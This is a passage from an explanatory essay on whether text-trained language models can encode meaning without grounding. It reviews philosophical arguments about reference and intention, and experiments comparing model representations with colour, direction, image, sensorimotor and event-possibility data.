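Her internalist answer is that meaning depends only on what is inside the system. We understand "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" although no such baby exists yet, because we understand the definition. She also cites a study in which no change to an animal's appearance, behaviour or other observable properties seemed to alter what children thought made it a raccoon, so they apparently believed in a hidden essence. Other researchers have argued that many such concepts get their meaning from their role in a theory, and Pavlick suggests that a defender of conceptual role semantics could say this of every word.

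The examples are weaker than the theory. We understand the phrase about the baby because we already know what "baby", "born" and "July" mean, so the definition doesn't explain where the meaning of those words comes from. The raccoon study shows that observable features don't define the concept, but it doesn't show that a child could acquire the concept without ever perceiving an animal. The study is also in some tension with internalism. If being a raccoon depends on a hidden fact about the animal, then that fact, rather than the children's beliefs, determines whether they have used the word correctly.

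A well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, retold by Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, also gives reason to doubt that conceptual role fixes what a word refers to. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is another chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both draw the same inferences from "water", such as that it is wet, quenches thirst and falls as rain. Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

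Pavlick can reply that referring may be one part of a word's role without being the main part. That reply is consistent, but it leaves the internalist answer incomplete for anyone who thinks meaning requires reference, and Mandelkern and Linzen say nearly everyone thinks so. Harman himself included perception and action in a concept's role. By his standard, a model trained only on text captures at most part of the role that "red" plays for us.

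### Words with a history

Externalists answer that what a word refers to depends on things outside the speaker's head. Pavlick gives the example of her paternal grandmother, Jean Pavlick. Few of her readers have met Jean or seen a picture of her, but they can now use the name to refer to her because they got it from someone who knows her. People learn many words this way, through a causal chain of speakers that leads back to the thing itself. Pavlick argues that a language model reading what people wrote belongs to this chain as much as any person does.

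Mandelkern and Linzen explain why philosophers find such chains plausible. Suppose ants leave tracks in the sand that happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student called Luke reads the same sentence in a one-sentence article, which is his only source of information about Peano, and texts it to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything. Although Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, he still refers to Peano because his community's use of the name goes back to Peano.

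On this view, the text that trains a model is more than form, because each word has a history that connects it to the world, whether or not the model has access to that history. However, this answers only part of the octopus argument. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Bender and Koller mainly ask whether a model can learn how words relate to the world, not whether its words have that relation. O's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if he would never recognise one.

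Reference may be too easy to achieve to help Pavlick much. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that words can refer derivatively, as copies of words that already referred. On their view, even if a program picks single words at random according to how often they occur in a text, the word "Shakespeare" in its output refers to Shakespeare. Such a program has no interesting representation of Shakespeare, and Pavlick's question is about representations. The causal chain removes one reason for ruling out language models, but it isn't evidence that they represent anything as people do.

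### Do speakers need an intention to refer?

Saul Kripke, one of the philosophers who developed the causal account, added a condition that Pavlick doesn't discuss, which is that a speaker must intend to use a name as earlier speakers did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition, so she isn't referring to the emperor when she uses it. The causal account with this condition therefore still requires an intention, though a weaker one than the intention to influence a listener.

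Mandelkern and Linzen consider how demanding this condition should be. It can't require an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, since Luke would then be referring to Gödel. Nor can it require explicit thoughts about one's linguistic community, since young children refer to things without having such thoughts. That leaves an implicit sense of belonging to a community and using its words as it does, which Luke has and ants lack. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have it, because having an intention might require consciousness, goals of one's own or something else that models lack. They mention the suggestion that models learn to represent writers' intentions in order to predict text, but a model could represent intentions without having them, just as a novelist can represent a murderer's intentions without sharing them.

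Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models' words have no literal meaning because models lack the required intentions. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is the kind of bat used in sport. Most people would judge that she said something false, although her listeners take her to mean the sports equipment. Her intention determines which "bat" she used. Both words have established histories in her community, so the causal chain can't determine which one it was. Hattangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to all words, since a sound or a mark could belong to many possible languages and, they argue, only the speaker's intentions settle which conventions apply.

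The bat example is a serious problem for anyone who relies on causal chains alone. It is weaker against a model whose internal states distinguish the word's two senses, as BERT's did for "bank". Researchers could check whether the model's representation of a particular use of "bat" was the one for the animal. Hattangadi and Schoubye could deny that this state is an intention, but it would be hard to argue that nothing inside the model supports one reading over the other.

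### Direct contact with the world

Pavlick argued this case in public four months before her paper appeared. On 24 March 2023, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a debate on whether language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding. Pavlick, David Chalmers and Gary Lupyan argued that they don't, against Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning.

In his slides *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) traces the demand for grounding back to Thomas Aquinas, who said that everything in the mind was first in the senses. He also attributes to Bender and Koller the view that models lack sensory grounding. This merges sensory grounding with communicative intent, which Pavlick objects to. Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intents, which can concern bank accounts or imaginary worlds as well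 as things we can see.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, makes the sensory objection more directly. He compares a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more words the learner doesn't understand.

Pavlick points out that children blind from birth develop language much as sighted children do, and says that a model learning "red" from text is no different from us learning most of what we know. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, Harnad answers an anonymous correspondent who makes a similar comparison. Harnad agrees that people learn most words through other words. He and his colleagues had found that someone who already knows a set of about 1,000 words could learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions alone. But those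 1,000 words must be grounded directly, through the ability to recognise and handle the things they name. Blind people have this ability through their other senses and use it to understand what sighted people tell them, whereas a text-only model has no such starting set.

This is a good reply to the comparison with blind children. It is less effective against conceptual role semantics, because Harnad treats the dictionary's circularity as a defect, whereas a strict internalist thinks meaning consists of such relations between symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine a man called Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages like "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to accept that his words refer to things outside. That seems right, but Izzy has a human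 brain and evidently wants to leave, so it is hard to know how much we can infer from his case about a language model.

Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, still denies that ChatGPT understands, but admits that nobody knows how it performs so well without direct grounding. He suspects that language has helpful regularities that appear only at a very large scale. He also counts feeling as part of understanding, because it feels like something to understand that the cat is on the mat. This is a more demanding notion of understanding than the one Pavlick is trying to explain.

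### What further training changes

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026, first circulated in 2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière accept Harnad's question but reject his answer. They distinguish five things people call grounding: links from a representation to the thing it represents, to the senses and movement, to other words, to speakers' shared practices, or to a body of knowledge. They argue that only the first matters here. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees on this point but considers the problem unsolved.

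They set two conditions for such a link. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, even if only through a long and indirect chain. Second, evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because it carries that information. Text can satisfy the first condition because its writers live in the world and what they write reflects it.

In a 2026 commentary on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet the condition about training, mainly through fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If a state in the model carries the information that Paris is the capital of France, and training rewards accurate answers, then training preserves the state partly because the information is correct. The state's function is therefore to carry that information. More tentatively, they say that text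 prediction alone might be enough in narrow domains such as board games, and the Othello network described earlier is an example.

Fine-tuning supports their case less clearly than this suggests. Human raters reward answers they believe, and they are sometimes wrong, so training may preserve states that track the raters' opinions instead of the facts. Wojciech Kryszak raises a related worry in a comment on the post. Engineers also tune simple automatic controllers until they work, and it seems odd to say that this tuning gives a controller's states meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim less than this objection assumes, since they say a state can represent something even if the system has no mind and doesn't understand language.

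On their account, a model can be grounded without a camera, and adding one doesn't guarantee grounding, because the model might represent only patterns of pixels. Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't help either if a separate controller moves the robot. More recent systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are better candidates for grounding because their training combines language with images and movements, and preserves states that help the robot succeed. When a language model works with search, external memory and other programs, it is unclear whether the model or the whole system does the representing.

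Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's concepts may not match ours at all, because its training rewards such different things. If so, language models could encode meaning and still be poor models of how people represent it.

### How much Pavlick needs

Pavlick says it doesn't matter for her purposes which of these theories is correct, as long as informed people can disagree about them. They clearly still do, since Hattangadi and Schoubye reached their conclusion in 2025 and Coelho Mollo and Millière published nearly the opposite one a few months later. She also doesn't need both of her answers to the demand for grounding. If conceptual role semantics is a reasonable theory, that is enough reason not to rule out text-only models.

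This argument shows only that the question is open. Philosophers disagree about most things, and an open question can still have an unlikely answer. Pavlick also allows that communicative intent and other kinds of grounding may be crucial to intelligence, which she thinks may require more than meaning does. But her argument shifts the burden of proof to critics, who can't dismiss a model merely because it learned from text and have to show that it explains people badly, especially for words like "red", where contact with the world should matter most.

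## Do concepts learned from text match concepts tied to perception?

If grounding affects what a system represents, researchers should be able to measure the difference. Pavlick proposes to look for it in conceptual spaces, the arrangements of concepts in a system's representations, where distances and directions reflect relations of meaning. The comparison is between the space of a model trained only on text and one derived from a system with some contact with the world, or from measurements of human perception. If every concept in one space can be paired with a counterpart in the other so that all the relations between concepts stay the same, any calculation that works in the grounded space would in principle work in the text-trained one too. Lack of grounding would then make no difference to that structure. Pavlick calls this comparison a necessary first step, because two systems could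 have identical concepts and still compute with them differently.

### Which way is north?

If north is at (0, 1), south at (0, −1), east at (1, 0) and west at (−1, 0), then opposite directions are 2 apart and neighbouring ones are √2, or about 1.41, apart. If north and south swap places, every distance stays the same. A model could therefore learn all the distances from text and still be unable to identify which direction is north.

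Four rotations of the compass and their mirror images share these distances, making eight possible arrangements. Pointing out north leaves two, since south must be opposite but east and west could still be swapped. Pointing out east leaves one. Pavlick compares this to being lost in the woods, where a person who learns which way is north and east immediately knows south and west. A text-trained model with the right structure should need only a few grounded examples, whereas a model without it would have to learn each direction separately.

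### Teaching GPT-3 directions and colours

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tried this with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and four versions of GPT-2, which have 124 million to 1.5 billion. These models accept only text, so the researchers wrote directions and colours as text. A direction was a grid of zeros with a single 1, which was in the top right corner for northeast. A colour was its RGB code, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue, so (255, 0, 0) meant red. The researchers didn't retrain the models, but gave them prompts that listed some grids or codes with their names and ended with a new one to name.

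In one test of directions, the examples covered only part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast, and the model had to name the rest. The colour prompts contained the three primary and three secondary colours plus 57 others (54 in Pavlick's 2023 article) close to one of them, such as shades of red and pink. The model had to name colours far from that group, such as navy.

GPT-3 might simply have memorised tables of colour codes from the internet. To check, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space or compass, so that "red" had a different code but the same relations to the other colours. They also made a shuffled world, with names assigned at random. A model that uses the relations between concepts should do equally well in the real and rotated worlds and badly in the shuffled one. GPT-3's first answer was right this often:

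| | Real world | Rotated world | Shuffled world | Guessing among directions or colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

This is the predicted pattern, although GPT-3 was wrong most of the time. Its top three answers included the right name in 60% of cases for directions and 34% for colours. The paper's text also gives an accuracy of over 40% for colours, but that figure matches an easier version of the task, in which the examples came from the whole colour range. No GPT-2 model got more than 14% of first answers right in either real world.

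The scoring was generous because an answer counted as right even if it was only part of the correct name, such as "red" for "deep tuscan red", so a model could score points by naming the nearest colour in the prompt. When the researchers required the exact name, accuracy on colours fell only to 19%. Accuracy on directions fell to between 10% and 14%, depending on the version of the test, which is about the same as guessing. The evidence from colours is therefore stronger than the evidence from directions. GPT-3 also failed to work out "northeast" and the other compound directions from examples of the four main ones.

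RGB codes are a poor substitute for seeing colours. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that a model may need only a rough sense of which numbers are close together to do this task, and that text could hardly capture more complex visual input.

### Colour words and how colours look

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, including Pavlick, used CIELAB, a colour space based on human vision in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They took 330 colour samples that 51 people had named, then compared the positions of the 18 most common colour words in CIELAB with the words' representations in BERT and two similar models.

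One of their methods compares similarities directly. If red and orange are more alike than red and blue in both spaces, that counts as an agreement. The score, Kendall's τ, is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 when all the colour words appeared in the same set of sentences. Ignoring ties, that means about 62% of comparisons were agreements. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so it is real, but it is modest. An older system that gives each word one fixed representation scored almost the same, 0.23.

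The other method fits a linear map, which can rotate, stretch and squash one space to make it resemble the other. For BERT, such maps explained up to 76 percentage points more of the variation in colour than maps fitted to shuffled colours. For simple counts of neighbouring words, the figure was 70 to 72 points. Ordinary patterns of word use therefore seem to contain much of the structure of colour, and a large network adds only a little.

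Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues link this to earlier findings that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects we care about are more often red or yellow, while backgrounds tend to be blue or green. Colour words matched less well if they often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", and better if they describe many different things.

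Pavlick considers the mismatches "a feature rather than a bug", because conceptual role semantics implies that a colour word's meaning depends on more than how the colour looks. She attributes them to words with several senses, such as "orange" and "violet", but in the paper's results both words are among the better matches. Her general point is reasonable, but it still needs to be checked whether people's own concepts of colour differ from the perceptual space in the same places. Without that check, mismatches can't count against her view, even though good matches count in its favour.

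### Giving pictures to a text-trained model

*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022), another study from Pavlick's lab, extended the test from colours to whole pictures. The researchers used an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, and multiplied its output by a matrix to put it in the same format as the word representations that a language model takes as input. They fed the result to GPT-J, a text-trained model with 6 billion parameters, added the words "A picture of", and let it continue. They trained the matrix on captioned images and left the encoder and GPT-J unchanged.

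They compared encoders trained on different amounts of language. The caption score below measures how well the output matched human-written captions.

| Image encoder | Language in its training | Named the right animal | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Full captions | 59% | 43.9 |
| NF-ResNet | Category labels | 43% | 28.5 |
| BEIT | None | 13% | 18.9 |
| Untrained NF-ResNet | None | 0.4% | 5.0 |

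BEIT is the most interesting case because neither it nor GPT-J had learned to connect words with pictures. With BEIT's representations, GPT-J usually named the wrong animal, but its mistakes were about as similar to the right animal as those it made with the other encoders. In an example Pavlick gives, it called a tennis racket a baseball bat. Broad visual properties carried over from BEIT to GPT-J, but most of the boundaries between categories didn't. After further training on category labels, BEIT's caption score rose to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's.

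Image input from BEIT even made GPT-J worse at answering questions about images. With four examples in the prompt, GPT-J's accuracy was 31.7%, compared with 37.0% without image input. This was partly because BEIT's representations contained less information about fine categories to begin with, as probing classifiers showed.

It is hard to tell how much P itself contributes to the captions. P uses about 12.6 million weights to turn CLIP's 3,072 numbers into GPT-J's 4,096, and its training images came from a collection of about three million. That is far more information than examples of north and east provide. P can also stretch some directions and discard others, so good captions don't show that distances in the two spaces match. The test with an untrained encoder shows that P can't produce good captions alone, but that encoder also gives P much less useful information. A stricter test would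 fit P without any pictures of animals and then ask GPT-J to name animals, much as Patel and Pavlick withheld shades of blue.

Merullo and colleagues also warn that captions can suggest that P passed on more information than it did. Once GPT-J has mentioned a beach, it may add a sandcastle because the two often occur together in text, even if P passed on no information about one.

### A proof that text is not enough

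Pavlick discusses one formal proof against such a match, given by Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They start from Bender and Koller's comparison between learning meaning from text and learning a programming language from code alone. Code often contains assertions such as "assert x == 3", which give some information about what expressions mean. Merrill and colleagues imagine a learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner succeeds if its representations show which expressions are equal in every context.

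In a language where each expression always has the same value, the learner can succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string with the same value, so "2+6" and "8" get the same representation.

The learner can fail when values depend on context. In the paper's example, each language has a hidden limit M, either a number or infinity, and its programs print whether n is less than M. If the learner tries n = 5, 80 and 1,000 and gets "true" each time, M could be infinite or it could be 1,001. Those two languages give different answers when n is 1,001. Trying larger numbers doesn't solve the problem, because if the answer is still "true" each time, M could be infinite or just above the largest number tried.

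Pavlick objects that the proof treats meaning as reference, which she says is incompatible with contemporary accounts of meaning in people. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they think a similar result is likely. Their definition of success also allows no mistakes. A person who had seen only the same three answers couldn't determine M either, so the difficulty comes from finite evidence, and sight and touch wouldn't remove it. Pavlick doesn't mention the positive result for simpler languages, although Patel and Pavlick cite the same paper when they say a match is possible in principle.

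### Two models that differ only in grounding

Text-only models usually do worse than people on questions about the physical world. Pavlick points out that lack of grounding may not be the cause, because people differ from language models in many other ways. A fair test would compare two models with the same design and the same training text, where only one also gets images or some other contact with the world. Even then, finding no difference might only mean that the researchers combined text and images badly.

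In *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* (Yun, Sun and Pavlick, 2021), Pavlick's lab compared a model trained on about 300,000 cooking videos and their transcribed speech with a matching model trained only on the transcripts. They made the same comparison with captioned photographs. One task was to choose the better way to do something physical, such as removing gloss from furniture with steel wool or with a cotton ball. With the simplest classifier, the video model got 58.5% right and the transcript-only model 57.9%. The largest gain on this task was about three points, for the photograph model with a more powerful classifier. In both models from the video comparison, the adjective the text had used for a noun, such as "sharp" for "knife", could be identified from the noun's representation about 99% of the time.

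Pavlick declines to use this null result as evidence that images add little to what text provides, though that conclusion would suit her. Her reasons are that the language was mostly about cooking and that the team may have chosen a poor way to combine video and text. This is consistent with her request that critics not read too much into a model's failures.

Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, ran a similar comparison on much larger models. They paired two text-only Llama 3.1 models with the Llama 3.2 vision models that Meta had built from them, and tested all four on text alone. The vision models were more accurate on seven sets of questions, scoring 77.5% against 68.0% in the smaller pair and 85.5% against 78.8% in the larger. The gap was widest for questions with the most concrete words, such as "apple" rather than "justice". This suggests that text alone supports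 abstract concepts better than concrete ones.

However, the models are less closely matched than those in the cooking study. The vision models have more parameters and were trained further on images combined with text, so some of the gain could come from the extra text or the longer training. Their advantage on more abstract questions is consistent with that. Roy and colleagues also report that words of similar concreteness cluster more tightly in the vision models. They say this effect is largest for the most concrete words, but their figures show a slightly larger effect for the most abstract ones.

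### Concepts of sensation and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) looks more directly at the concepts for which Pavlick says grounding should matter. It compares human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from language models. The ratings cover the senses (such as how strongly people experience something by touch), movement (such as how much something involves the hands), and features related to neither (such as how pleasant a word is). The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, according to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where several of the researchers work.

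The models resembled people most on the ratings that involve neither the senses nor movement, less on the sensory ratings, and very little on the movement ratings. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on the visual ratings.

This is the best evidence here that text leaves something out, because the deficit is largest where a defender of grounding would expect it. Pavlick could object that ratings measure performance, and that a model might represent how a ball feels in the hand without being able to express it as a score. That is possible, but someone would have to find that information inside the models. A stronger objection is that these commercial models weren't built as matched pairs. The link between images and the visual ratings is suggestive, but other differences between the models could also affect their scores.

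### What can happen in the world

Text also seems to provide a good deal of knowledge about what can happen in the world. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Pavlick's lab presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, used sentences about four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is commonplace, with snow unlikely, with fire impossible, and with yesterday nonsensical. These categories differ in more than likelihood. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that people give impossible and nonsensical events almost the same near-zero likelihood, yet can easily tell them apart.

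For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues took matched sentences, subtracted one sentence's representation from the other's and averaged the results. This gives a direction v that runs, for example, from impossible to commonplace. To classify two new sentences with representations r₁ and r₂, they compared r₁·v with r₂·v to see which sentence lay further along that direction.

Directions found using one set of sentences also sorted sentences from other sets. Impossible events in the original set, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, broke physical laws, while the new ones included biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions sorted sentences at least as well as the probability the model assigned to each sentence. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* reports roughly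 85% accuracy even in distinguishing unlikely events from impossible ones, where guessing would give 50%.

The representations also reflected disagreement among people. Some people think cleaning a floor with a hat is impossible, and others think it is only unlikely. When people split evenly over a sentence, the researchers' analysis of the models also tended to give about even odds. The distinction between unlikely and impossible events appeared last as models got larger and were trained for longer, and young children also find it hard.

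Lepori and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that changing these directions changes what a model writes. They also had no comparable model trained on video as well as text, which might do better still. But the contrast with Xu's results makes sense, because people write a great deal about what fire does to things and what a drink is for, so a text-trained model has plenty of evidence about which events are possible. People have much less reason to describe how their hands move when they pick up a glass.
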